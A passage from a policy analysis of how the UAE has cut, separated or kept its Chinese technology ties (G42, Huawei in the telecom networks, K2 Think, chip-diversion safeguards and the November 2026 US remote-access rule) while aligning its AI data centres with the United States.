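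The record of G42's Chinese shareholdings is less clear. G42 told CSIS that in November 2023 it had "willingly" sold its stakes in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and in two former Huawei businesses, the server maker xFusion and the phone brand Honor. In February 2024, 42XFund announced that it had sold all its investments in China. Gallagher was pleased, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024), but he added that no company in China is truly private.

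Five months later, Bloomberg (2024) reported that the fund still had stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com, and that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company, had taken over its management. Lunate belongs to International Holding Company (IHC), which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. His private firm, Royal Group, owns most of IHC and is also G42's parent. The Chinese assets therefore left G42 but stayed within Sheikh Tahnoon's group of companies, and he also chairs G42. CSIS concluded that this looked more like a reorganisation than a real divestment.

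The terms of G42's promise are secret, so it is hard to say whether the transfer broke it. Moving the fund was enough if BIS mainly wanted to keep Chinese investors and partners away from the company that would handle American chips, but it did very little if the aim was to stop Abu Dhabi from financing Chinese technology. Bloomberg's sources thought the move raised questions about the spirit of the deal.

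China, which has retaliated against other countries for removing its equipment, did not publicly complain about G42. CSIS thought this might point to a quiet understanding between the two governments. Another possible explanation is that Beijing lost only some ageing servers and very little investment, and saw no reason to start a dispute with a friendly government.

### What Microsoft required

G42's promises became contractual in April 2024, when Microsoft invested in the company. Microsoft (2024) announced that it would take a $1.5 billion stake and a board seat, and that G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed a binding "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". The US and UAE governments helped to shape the agreement but are not parties to it. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, it covers cybersecurity,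 data protection, export controls and the responsible use of AI.

According to L'Orient Today, a Lebanese newspaper, the United States required G42 to remove all Chinese equipment from its facilities as a condition of the deal. CSIS, citing earlier reporting, says G42 may not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance and needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or with armed forces.

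Washington saw the expulsion of Huawei as the main benefit of the partnership. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the partnership a "positive development" for that reason, according to Fortune (2024).

These obligations apply to G42, not to the rest of the Emirati economy. The researchers who visited in 2024 could not establish what the government was doing about other technology companies, and they advised American officials to ask. The obvious company to ask about was e& (formerly Etisalat), the larger of the two phone operators. It worked with Huawei and owned 40% of Khazna, the data centre developer that is now building Stargate UAE. In February 2025 e& announced it would sell that stake to G42, MGX and the American investor Silver Lake. Whether or not anyone intended this, the sale meant that a large Huawei customer would no longer part-own the data centres where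 American chips would go.

### Huawei in the phone networks

Huawei's role in the Emirati networks has grown. The operators e& and du both use Huawei equipment for 5G-Advanced, a faster upgrade of 5G. SAMENA Trends' *e& Deploys GCC’s First Dual-Band 64T64R MetaAAU, advancing 5G Network Sustainably* (2025) reported that e& became the first operator in the Gulf to put a new type of Huawei radio unit on its live network in 2025. Du launched its 5G-Advanced service with Huawei, according to RCR Wireless' *du, Huawei launch 5G-Advanced in UAE*. The law firm CMS's *5G regulation and law in UAE* puts du's rollout at hundreds of base stations, with national coverage planned by 2026.

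The longest known commitment dates from just before the UAE joined Pax Silica. On 17 December 2025, five days after the group's launch, Huawei's *du first global integration of 25Gbps E-band Backhaul into 5G-A* (2025) announced a three-year agreement with du. The agreement followed the deployment of a very fast microwave link of the kind that connects phone masts to the rest of the network. Huawei called it a framework for joint innovation and "not just a procurement arrangement". If the agreement runs its full term, it will end in late 2028.

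Joining Pax Silica did not slow this cooperation. In March 2026 du and Huawei signed a memorandum on the next phase of 5G-Advanced, with peak speeds of 10 gigabits per second, according to Al Bawaba's *du and Huawei partner to deliver 10gbps network experience through 5G-A technology* (2026). RCR Wireless' *Du targets 10Gbps 5G-A upgrade with Huawei* lists malls, airports and hotels among the places to be covered, and driverless vehicles among the possible uses. The memorandum isn't an order, so it doesn't prove that du has bought anything more, but du was clearly happy to advertise the relationship two months after the ceremony in Abu Dhabi.

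In April, e& and Huawei completed a trial of "network slicing", which divides one physical network into several virtual ones with guaranteed performance, according to Mid-East.Info's *e& and Huawei redefine 5G-Advanced with intelligent dynamic network slicing* (2026). That spring, the UAE's telecoms regulator backed the upper 6 GHz band, a new set of frequencies for fast mobile service, alongside both operators, Huawei, Honor and Nokia, Fast Company Middle East reported. Two months later, the regulator was in the UAE's delegation at the Pax Silica summit. It would probably be responsible for enforcing any Emirati ban on Huawei equipment.

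It is unclear whether the next contract involves Chinese technology. On 18 June 2026, e& (2026) announced that it had hired an unnamed "strategic infrastructure partner" to build what it called the world's first commercial network in that band. The equipment has 256 transmitters and receivers at each site, compared with the standard 64, and e& planned to open the network in the second half of the year, according to Zawya. Huawei is the most likely candidate because it has promoted the band heavily and already works with e&, but Nokia has also backed the band.

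If the partner left unnamed in June is Huawei, the omission may mean that the tie had become slightly embarrassing but no weaker. In April e& had put Huawei's name in the headline, and the June announcement came about a week before the Pax Silica summit in Washington. But companies also leave out suppliers' names for routine reasons.

Neither operator depends on Huawei alone. Du also uses Nokia on its 5G-Advanced network (Tanner, *Du and Nokia deploy six-carrier aggregation tech on 5G-A network*). For the optical network that will carry growing cloud and AI traffic, e& chose Ciena, an American company (Tanner, *e& UAE taps Ciena to deploy future-proof DWDM network*). The choice would fit a policy of keeping Huawei away from American data centres, but e& hasn't described it that way, and Ciena is a leading supplier that any operator might choose.

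No American rule or agreement requires the UAE to remove Huawei from its phone networks. The July 2026 rule in the Federal Register contains no condition about national telecoms equipment. Gulf News' *Major move* reports that at the January signing, Helberg spoke of tackling "coercive dependencies" and exploring joint work on 6G. But the UAE's largest operator is now laying what it calls the foundation for 6G, and may be doing so with Huawei.

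### Why the F-35 sale stalled over those networks

The United States once asked the UAE to remove Huawei from the whole country, and failed. On its last day in office in January 2021, the first Trump administration agreed to sell the UAE 50 F-35 stealth fighters in a $23 billion package that included drones and munitions. The Biden administration then pressed the UAE to remove Huawei from its networks before the aircraft arrived, which was expected in 2026 or 2027. Emirati officials replied that they would need more time and an affordable alternative.

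In December 2021 the UAE suspended the talks, citing technical requirements, restrictions on how it could use the aircraft, and cost. Huawei was not the only obstacle. Earlier that month the UAE had ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France. In September 2024 an Emirati official said the country did not expect to reopen the talks even if Trump returned to office.

The reason Washington would withhold the F-35 from the UAE over phone masts but later send the country hundreds of thousands of AI chips is mostly physical. A mobile network's radio transmitters and receivers are spread over the whole country, including around air bases. American officials feared that China could use the network to collect information about the F-35, whose value depends on rivals knowing as little as possible about how it appears to their sensors. The network would also carry the calls and locations of the people who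 fly and repair the jet.

For the F-35, Washington needed the UAE to cut its ties to Chinese technology in its phone network, because an aircraft can't avoid that network. For chips, it could settle for keeping them separate from Chinese technology, since a data centre can have its own cables, guards and equipment.

The UAE also had more to lose by refusing the American conditions on chips than those on fighters. France could supply good fighters without conditions on Huawei, but no supplier outside the United States could provide AI chips of the same quality in the same numbers. The UAE gave up Huawei only to get the chips, and only inside the data centres. This is consistent with hedging, though a loyal American ally might also be unwilling to rebuild its phone networks in exchange for 50 aircraft.

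The July 2026 rule eased exports of many military goods to the UAE but did not settle whether it can buy F-35s, because the State Department and the Pentagon handle fighter sales. American worries about military technology reaching China also remain. The UAE and Chinese air forces held a joint exercise in Xinjiang in July 2024, and FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, has highlighted allegations that technology useful for Chinese missiles passed through G42 to Huawei.

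### Chinese clouds and Huawei's AI chips

Chinese cloud companies are well established in the UAE. Alibaba opened its first data centre in Dubai in 2016 and a second in October 2025. L'Orient Today describes Huawei as a major provider of 5G and cloud services in the Gulf.

Chinese-owned cloud companies can still rent out storage and ordinary computing in the UAE. A retailer in Dubai, for example, can keep its website on Alibaba's cloud without affecting anything the US government controls. But these companies can't easily offer what Stargate UAE will offer, because they need an American licence for advanced chips wherever they operate, as Wise, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, explains. G42 moved its main systems to Azure under its contract with Microsoft.

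The separation between American and Chinese technology is least clear at e&. In 2022 it launched a product with Huawei for running cloud software at the edge of its 5G network, close to the customer, a few months after launching a similar one with Microsoft. In February 2024 it agreed to work with Huawei to save energy across its systems, including data centres. Eight months later it signed a $1 billion cloud agreement with Amazon. CSIS could not tell from the public statements whether Huawei's work might extend to data centres that American companies operate.

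Huawei has also tried to sell AI chips to the UAE, using Washington's slow licensing as a sales argument. A senior Microsoft representative told CSIS that it used this argument "to the extreme". In 2025 Huawei offered a few thousand of its older Ascend processors to buyers in the Gulf and South-East Asia, but the UAE reportedly showed little interest, and no large Emirati purchase is known.

American rules help keep Huawei's Ascend chips out of the UAE. In May 2025 BIS warned that using them anywhere in the world could break US export controls, because their makers had probably used American technology without permission. G42 could hardly run Ascend chips while asking BIS to approve exports of Nvidia's. But the rule has not been needed much so far, because Huawei struggles to make enough chips for China, let alone for a campus that might need millions.

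Emirati officials repeatedly told CSIS that they were willing to give up Chinese AI because American technology was better. That reason would no longer hold if Huawei caught up. Microsoft officials believed that the UAE would be locked in by then, since moving AI systems from one company's chips and cloud to another's is slow and expensive. CSIS doubted this, because a company with G42's money can hire engineers to do the work. G42 already aims to write its software so that customers don't need to know which chips run it. Its partners in that effort, Cerebras and Qualcomm, are American, but the same approach would make a later switch to Huawei easier.

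### Chinese models and K2 Think

Anyone in the UAE can use a Chinese AI model, and no American or Emirati rule is known to forbid it. The best-known Chinese models have open weights (the published numbers that make up a trained model), so using them doesn't require a contract with a Chinese company, or Chinese cloud services or chips. Microsoft, for example, has offered a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek to Azure customers since January 2025. Downloads leave little public trace, so it is hard to measure how much the UAE uses Chinese models.

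K2 Think is an unusually visible example of reliance on a Chinese model. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and G42 released it in September 2025 as an Emirati model for mathematics, coding and science. Its developers started from Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had trained and given away. They trained it further to reason step by step at length, rewarded it for answers that a computer could verify, and had it plan before answering. It ran on chips from Cerebras, whose largest customer was G42.

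The first K2 Think was therefore a Chinese model with Emirati training on American hardware. Its developers included G42, which had promised to leave China. G42 does not seem to have broken any promise by working on the model. The model ran on hardware outside Alibaba's control, so it did not send Alibaba any data. But most of its basic knowledge and ability came from China, and the developers would have needed Alibaba to keep publishing its work to improve the model in the same way.

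In December 2025 the university released K2-V2, a model with 70 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch. In January 2026 it released K2 Think V2, which is built on K2-V2 instead of Qwen, and described the new version as fully sovereign. Sovereignty here means independence from any foreign developer, including American ones, so the change is poor evidence that the UAE was moving towards Washington. The change also applies to only one family of models, and other Emirati developers remain free to build on Qwen.

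### Cameras, driverless taxis and research

There is less evidence on surveillance than on phone networks, and it is older. Hikvision, the Chinese camera maker, has a regional office in Dubai. SenseTime, which makes face-recognition software, chose Abu Dhabi for a regional headquarters in 2019, the same year the United States put both companies on the Entity List. There is no public count of Chinese cameras in Emirati cities and no sign of a programme to remove them. The Microsoft contract keeps American AI out of G42's surveillance work, but it doesn't stop a police force from buying Chinese equipment.

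Driverless cars are the fastest-growing Chinese technology on the UAE's streets. WeRide, from Guangzhou, got the country's first national licence for self-driving vehicles in 2023. In November 2025 it began commercial driverless rides in Abu Dhabi through the American company Uber's app. Baidu, a Chinese search and AI company, agreed with Dubai's transport authority in March 2025 on a fleet that could reach 1,000 cars by 2028. These cars carry cameras and other sensors around the city all day, which the US government considers a security risk. It has banned Chinese self-driving software from new cars sold in America from the 2027 model year, but the ban does not apply in Dubai.

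American restrictions on the transfer of space technology have ended at least one research project with China. In 2023 they stopped the UAE's plan to send a small rover to the Moon on the Chang'e-7 mission. Genetic research has moved towards American partners. China's BGI had worked with G42 on a plan to collect the population's genetic data. By April 2024 the Emirati Genome Program had sequenced more than 500,000 genomes, and researchers were analysing anonymised data from it on an Azure-based platform. The partners included the Broad Institute, an American research centre. It is less clear what has happened to ordinary university collaboration with China, which neither government appears to have restricted in general.

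### Emirati money in Chinese technology

Abu Dhabi remained invested in Chinese technology companies after G42 withdrew. Lunate sells a fund that tracks Chinese and Hong Kong shares, and when CSIS examined it, Alibaba made up 27.7% of the fund, the delivery company Meituan 18.9% and the phone maker Xiaomi 8.1%. These holdings are weak evidence of policy because an index fund holds whatever is in its index. CYVN, an Abu Dhabi government investment company, made a more deliberate investment in 2023, putting about $3 billion into the Chinese electric car maker NIO and becoming its largest shareholder.

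The most telling recent investment is in MiniMax, a Chinese developer of AI models. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, was one of the main early backers of MiniMax's share sale. The company listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, five days before the UAE signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

With Washington's encouragement, MGX took 15% of the company that now runs TikTok in the United States. The deal closed on 22 January 2026 and reduced the share held by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to just under 20%. The investment was more a favour to the Trump administration than a bet on China, but it made MGX a partner of ByteDance, whose shares G42 had sold to reassure Americans.

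Abu Dhabi has therefore separated its Chinese investments from the companies that deal with American chips. It has kept those investments, and no public American rule requires it to give them up.

### How each layer sorts

The table shows the classification that best fits each tie and the instrument mainly responsible for it. Some layers have two rows because the UAE treated parts of them differently.

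| Layer | Change since 2023 | Treatment | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile networks | Grown | Left alone | None |
| Hardware in G42's data centres | Removed | Cut | 2023 understanding with BIS, then the Microsoft contract |
| Chinese clouds | Grown | Separated | US licence rule for Chinese-owned companies; Microsoft contract for G42 |
| Huawei's AI chips | No known large purchase | Kept out | US guidance of May 2025, and short supply |
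| Open-weight models | Probably grown | Left alone | None |
| K2 Think | Qwen replaced | Cut | The developers' own choice |
| Surveillance equipment | Unclear | Left alone; G42's American AI separated | Microsoft contract |
| Driverless taxis | Grown | Left alone | None |
| Moon mission with China | Ended | Cut | US rules on space technology |
| G42's China fund | Moved to Lunate | Separated | 2023 understanding with BIS |
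| Other Emirati investment | Continued | Left alone | None |

Neither the Pax Silica Declaration nor the San Francisco Declaration appears in the last column. The understanding with BIS achieved more than anything the UAE has signed in public, even though it was an unusual instrument. It was secret, and it relied on what BIS could do to G42 if the company refused.

### Before and after January 2026

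Between 2023 and the end of 2024, G42 removed its Huawei hardware, sold or transferred its Chinese shares and agreed to the Microsoft contract, and the Moon project ended. In 2025, BIS warned about Huawei's chips and e& decided to sell its share of Khazna. The second K2 Think came out in the month the UAE signed Pax Silica, but the university had already trained its replacement for Qwen by December 2025.

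The UAE is not known to have cut any large Chinese tie since then. In telecoms, ties have instead grown, with du's memorandum in March and e&'s trial in April. The July rule gave G42 a strong reason not to return to Chinese suppliers while its approval is up for renewal, but no new break with them was announced.

Some ties may have been cut without an announcement. Phone operators also replace equipment over many years, so the effects of a decision made in 2026 might not be visible until much later. The San Francisco Declaration is too recent to have affected du's three-year contract. The next test will probably come when that contract ends in late 2028, or earlier if Washington makes Huawei's role in the networks a condition for selling the UAE something it can't buy from France.

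## How American technology in the UAE is kept from China

The UAE has mostly kept its Chinese ties but moved them away from American chips, so its arrangement with Washington depends on keeping the two apart. The safeguards would probably stop anyone from taking large numbers of chips out of Abu Dhabi. It is much harder to tell how well they control who uses the chips and what those users learn, because G42 and the two governments have published almost no results. Until November 2026, American law also generally let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy.

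### Three forms of diversion

The simplest form of diversion is shipping controlled chips onward to a buyer that the exporting government has not authorised. For example, a trading company in Dubai imports servers that end up in a data centre in China. This is ordinary smuggling, and it leaves a physical trace because the servers are no longer where the buyer said they would be.

Chips can also stay in Abu Dhabi while a customer in Shanghai uses them over a network. All cloud services work this way, so remote access counts as diversion only if the United States has barred that customer or that use.

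Knowledge can also leak, whether it is a chip design, the weights of a trained AI model, or what an engineer remembers after changing jobs. A copied file is harder to notice than a stolen server because the original is still there.

A safeguard against one of these risks may do nothing about the others. An inspector can count the processors in a hall to confirm that none has left the building, but the count doesn't show who is using them. Customer checks can establish who rents the chips, but they don't detect an employee copying a model. Securing the network doesn't prevent servers from being diverted before they reach the building.

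BIS treats these as separate problems when it writes detailed conditions. Its January 2026 rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the buyer to screen customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. The exporter must list remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. BIS has not published the conditions it set for G42, so outsiders can't compare them with those in the China rule.

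### The safeguards and who checks them

| Safeguard | What it protects best | Who checks | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government assurances | All three, on paper | The two governments | General statements |
| US export control officer | Location of the chips | BIS | That the post exists |
| Emirati trade controls | Goods crossing the border | Emirati authorities, with BIS | The law, and praise from BIS |
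| Customer screening | Remote access | The seller and the data centre operator | The American rules, but no results |
| Physical and network security | Chips and knowledge | G42 and its American partners | Very little |
| Regulated Technology Environment | Remote access, and perhaps the rest | G42, reportedly with both governments | Descriptions, but no known audit |

The UAE promised in the May 2025 framework to protect American technology. It has some incentive to keep that promise because a breach would endanger its chip supply, but only if the breach would be detected.

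BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who visits companies that have received American goods and checks that the goods are there and that the companies are using them as declared. These visits work well for finding missing servers. But BIS has only about a dozen such officers worldwide, and the one in the UAE also covers other countries in the region. One officer can do little more than sample a campus with hundreds of thousands of processors.

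The UAE also has its own export control law, which covers goods made in the country and goods passing through its ports. In the July 2026 Federal Register rule, BIS called the country "a regional leader" in such controls. But the law's main purpose is to stop the spread of weapons, and most other countries have not copied the American chip controls. Emirati customs officers therefore may not have grounds under their own law to stop Nvidia servers bound for China.

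The companies involved are mostly responsible for screening customers. Because Chinese-owned buyers need a licence wherever they are, exporters must find out who ultimately owns each customer. A legal analysis on Mondaq recommends reviewing past sales as well, since BIS's May 2026 guidance referred companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations. The guidance also let genuine data centre operators keep using chips they already had, until further notice.

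Physical and network security includes guards, controlled entry to the computer halls, and networks that prevent customers from accessing one another's data. It also included removing Huawei's equipment from G42's data centres. Microsoft directly controls its own chips in the UAE and has strong commercial reasons to protect them, so its data centres there have at least one experienced overseer that doesn't answer to Abu Dhabi.

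### The Regulated Technology Environment

G42 and Core42 call their compliance system the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). When G42 received its first chip authorisation in November 2025, it announced that the RTE would govern how it used the chips. It described the RTE as "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines, according to AI Spectrum India's repost of the announcement, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. This could mean that BIS inspected and approved the system, or only that G42 designed it to meet BIS's guidelines. The State Department was more reserved after meeting Emirati officials in March 2026, acknowledging "progress" in building the RTE and calling it "already operational", Bloomberg Government reported.

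Helberg gave Congress the most specific public description. The UAE Embassy quotes him as saying that G42's platform uses cryptography and end-user verification "to track every token on their cluster". Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The platform would therefore record which verified user sent which work to the chips, and cryptography can make such a record very hard to alter undetected.

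If the RTE works as Helberg described, it addresses remote access, which guards and inspectors can't see. That would make it more useful than most of the other safeguards. It would still depend on G42 knowing who its customers are, because even a complete record of a customer's activity doesn't show who owns the customer. Helberg called the system voluntary and "an act of good faith". If so, G42 could presumably weaken it without breaking a rule, unless the unpublished conditions on its chips require the system.

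G42 and its American partners were also exploring a "common operating picture", a military term for a display that gives everyone involved the same information. The State Department's statement, in UAE Preferred's *US UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*, describes it as an addition to the RTE that would support transparency and coordination. But G42 had already written in November 2025 that its chip licences built on a common operating picture. G42 may have used the phrase in a different sense, or announced the system before it was ready. A live view for American officials would be the strongest safeguard, but neither government is known to have announced that one is running.

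In a speech on the UAE Embassy's *Ambassador Al Otaiba* page, Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, calls the RTE a "gold standard" that is "rigorous and transparent, with active oversight by both governments". He says it is part of the reason the UAE joined Pax Silica. The system may well be transparent to American officials, but not to anyone else, since there is no known public audit, list of incidents or count of customers G42 has turned away.

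### The evidence of leaks

No court is known to have found that G42 or the Emirati government passed American technology to China. American courts have convicted people of smuggling other goods through the UAE, mostly to Iran. In 2010, for example, a Californian businessman pleaded guilty to sending vacuum pumps to Iran through an Emirati free zone. Such cases show that smugglers have used the country's ports and trading companies to hide where shipments were going, but they are not good evidence about a guarded data centre owned by a company under close American scrutiny.

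Court cases about AI chips have involved South-East Asia more than the UAE. In November 2025, American prosecutors charged four people in Florida with sending Nvidia processors to China through Malaysia and Thailand. A year later, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that "computers were smuggled" to China with Nvidia chips in them. He had previously denied that the company's products were reaching China this way, according to *Jensen Huang tells US Senate 'computers were smuggled' to China* (Combs, 2026). His testimony confirms that such smuggling happens, but it does not show that the UAE was involved.

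American officials have publicly stated some of their concerns about the UAE, as the House committee on China did in its 2024 letter about G42. In the July 2026 rule, BIS mostly praises the UAE, but it also warns about "illicit procurement networks" and says it works with the Emirati authorities to keep them from exploiting the country's new status and excellent transport links.

The most serious allegations come from anonymous sources. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that American intelligence agencies feared advanced technology could reach China through G42 and were worried about the company's work with Huawei. The allegation about missile technology and Huawei comes from later press reports, which described intelligence from 2022. In January 2025, a source told Reuters that organised smuggling of AI chips to China had been traced to Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE.

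These reports deserve some weight, because intelligence agencies often know about diversion years before a prosecutor can prove it. But the agencies have not published the intelligence, so outsiders cannot check how strong it is or whether the technology was American. The reports about G42 also concern the period before it finished removing Huawei from its business. Sheikh Tahnoon and Peng Xiao were in charge of the company then and still are, so these reports are better evidence about how far to trust its leaders than about its present controls.

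Members of Congress have cited these concerns, and the dispute over the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, in opposing looser controls. Just Security similarly found it "unclear what larger U.S. security interests" the July rule served. According to Hancock, the chip bills that lawmakers wanted in the annual defence bill include the Chip Security Act. The Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are, which would help against smuggling but wouldn't identify a remote user. Congress is not united against the UAE, however. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told the Emirati delegation in March that Congress highly valued the partnership.

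### What G42 and Core42 reply

Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, answered critics of the July rule after speaking at the Aspen Security Forum that month. He called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and argued that the UAE's higher export status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026).

There is a reasonable case for his view. A company with legal access to Nvidia's best chips has a lot to lose by helping a smuggler. Its American partners also work inside its data centres and can notice things there that an official in Washington can't. If the United States refused to sell, the UAE would have less reason to keep Huawei out and to let Americans in.

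At another event, Al Kaissi said that the operative word was "verified", and listed export controls, cybersecurity, and physical and logical security as parts of a trusted system, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*. Verification is a better standard than trust, but outsiders can't yet apply it to Core42.

He also argued, while at G42, that export controls were a weak defence at best, and preferred "responsible diffusion that builds market share", as the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Business Council Tech Meeting Breaks New Ground on U.S.-U.A.E. AI Acceleration Partnership* reports. This may be a sound commercial strategy, and David Sacks made much the same argument for selling the chips. But market share does not prevent leaks, and having more chips in the UAE means there are more to guard.

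### The remote-access rule of November 2026

In 2009 BIS decided that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. A data centre could therefore serve customers in a country even if shipping the same chips there required a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This made some sense when cloud computing was mostly websites and storage, but much less once the main reason to buy a chip was to train an AI model, which a customer can do from another continent.

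The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who said they had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau.

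An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to a Chinese company. The rule uses the same headquarters test as the existing controls on buying chips, so it covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai. BIS will decide applications case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). To get a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies the trillions of operations it can do per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's GB300 can do about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 60,000. The limit is therefore about 200 of these chips, or slightly less than three full racks. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's older H800 chips, which have a combined TPP of about 32 million. The new limit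 is a little over a third of that.

A Chinese customer would reach this limit with about 200 of the roughly 100,000 GB300s that the first phase of Stargate UAE should hold.

If a Core42 data centre in Abu Dhabi rented one rack of 72 GB300s to a company from Shanghai, it would be supplying about 4.3 million TPP. The new rule would not require a licence for that, although the unpublished conditions on Core42's chips might still forbid it. Five racks would supply 21.6 million TPP, and the chips would then need a licence. Core42's place on the list of approved entities does not override controls of this kind.

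Core42 would also need a licence if it bought the chips for an Emirati bank and later rented them to the Shanghai company, because the use would have changed. If the company was already a customer before the rule came out, Core42 would have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that BIS counts linked data centres together if they share work as one system. The law firm also considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier remote access contestable, so operators with old Chinese contracts may face a dispute.

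Microsoft seems to face the same limit in Abu Dhabi, since the control applies to data centres anywhere and BIS describes no general exemption for American companies. The control does exempt recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, so a Chinese retailer could run one on chips in the UAE.

The rule depends on who the customer is, not on where the AI model comes from, so an Emirati company can still run a DeepSeek or Alibaba model on Nvidia chips for its own purposes.

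No Chinese company is publicly known to rent G42's American chips, so G42 may not have lost any business because of the rule. The rule's main effect in the UAE is to make public a condition that may previously have been private. Emirati officials can now tell Beijing that American law requires a licence, which is easier than explaining a choice of their own.

The same rule also repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its export classification for model weights. BIS had never enforced that classification, so little changed in practice. But American export law now does much more to control who uses a chip than who receives a model trained on it.

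The repeal also removed the worldwide licence requirement that BIS had relied on in July to control the most powerful chips in the UAE. BIS doesn't mention the UAE in its summary of the new rule, but it presumably kept the requirement for Emirati buyers outside the approved list, because it would be odd to require licences there for weaker chips but not for stronger ones.

In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar called the rule "an important step". How well it works will depend on data centre operators, who have to investigate who owns their customers and report any problems, though they often have a financial incentive not to find them.

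### Why Nvidia stopped shipping to South-East Asia but not the UAE

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A week after the rule took effect, The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped deliveries to the region. This was Nvidia's decision, because the rule requires licences but does not ban sales. Nvidia is not known to have stopped shipments to the UAE.

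The UAE was therefore treated differently from the South-East Asian countries, but the difference is smaller than it looks. In November BIS imposed on those countries a restriction that most buyers in the UAE had faced since 2023. For American companies, the terms are in one way easier in Malaysia. Any company headquartered in the United States can receive chips there without a licence if the exporter files the required reports, whereas in the UAE only eight named American companies can.

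The UAE's own institutions can get chips much more easily than Malaysia's. The UAE's government, G42 and Core42 can get them without a licence, but the new rule has no list of approved entities that would let the Malaysian government or a Malaysian AI company do the same.

Part of the explanation is a scandal in Singapore. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a company based there, of passing Nvidia chips to China, and Huang resigned over an affair with one of Megaspeed's former executives. Arab News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported the new rule and the resignation together. The UAE had no comparable public case that autumn, and it had an agreement with Washington and a record of support in the war with Iran.

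Membership in Pax Silica doesn't explain the difference. Singapore was a founding member and signed the San Francisco Declaration with the UAE on 15 November. The next day, BIS released the text naming Singapore as a diversion risk.

BIS is not known to have published evidence that chips are less likely to leak from Dubai than from Singapore or Kuala Lumpur. The UAE could also lose its better treatment quickly. The commerce secretary can add a country to the five after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS has warned that it may downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, and the UAE had held its new status for only four months.

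## The case that the UAE has chosen the American bloc

The case that the UAE has chosen the American technology bloc is strong for its AI data centres and much weaker for the rest of its technology. Two facts support the case better than the January 2026 signature, which commentators who make it often cite first. Abu Dhabi has American chips, cloud services and partners, and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, three months after the press reported that Washington wanted its partners to stay out of Chinese AI initiatives.

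### What counts as joining a bloc

A technology bloc is a group of countries that rely on one another's technology and restrict a rival group's access to it. Trade alone is not enough to form one. Much of the world buys phones made in China without belonging to a Chinese bloc.

The clearest precedent is CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union, China and other communist countries between 1950 and 1994. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members agreed in Paris on common lists of goods, and each enforced them under its own law. Pax Silica could therefore be a bloc even though its declarations aren't binding, but its lack of a common list is a more serious shortcoming.

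By this definition, a country has joined a bloc if it depends on other members for technology it can't easily do without and helps keep that technology from the rival, under its own rules or another member's. It should also have turned down something useful from the rival, since otherwise it might just be a good customer. Japan meets these conditions. It relies on American chips and software, and since 2023 it has required its companies to get licences before selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China, one of their biggest markets.

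Kazakhstan doesn't meet them. It has joined both Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai whose founding agreement was signed in July 2026.

### The argument in four premises

Few writers set out the whole case for the UAE. Assembled from several of them, it runs as follows:

1. Pax Silica is a bloc aimed at China.
2. Signing its declaration is a choice of side and not a formality.
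3. The most advanced layers of the UAE's AI depend on American suppliers.
4. That dependence would be costly to reverse.

The first two premises are political and the last two are practical, and each pair supports the case independently. If the UAE could not run its data centres without Nvidia and Microsoft, it would be tied to the American side even if its signature meant nothing. A promise to stay out of Chinese projects would still amount to choosing the American bloc, even if the UAE could easily switch suppliers.

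### Is Pax Silica aimed at China?

Helberg's career has centered on the rivalry with China. He served on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and founded a forum that brings technology investors together with members of Congress, according to the Hudson Institute. Bean's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* recounts Helberg's argument in his 2021 book *The Wires of War* that the contest with China over computing, AI and their supply chains would shape the world's future.

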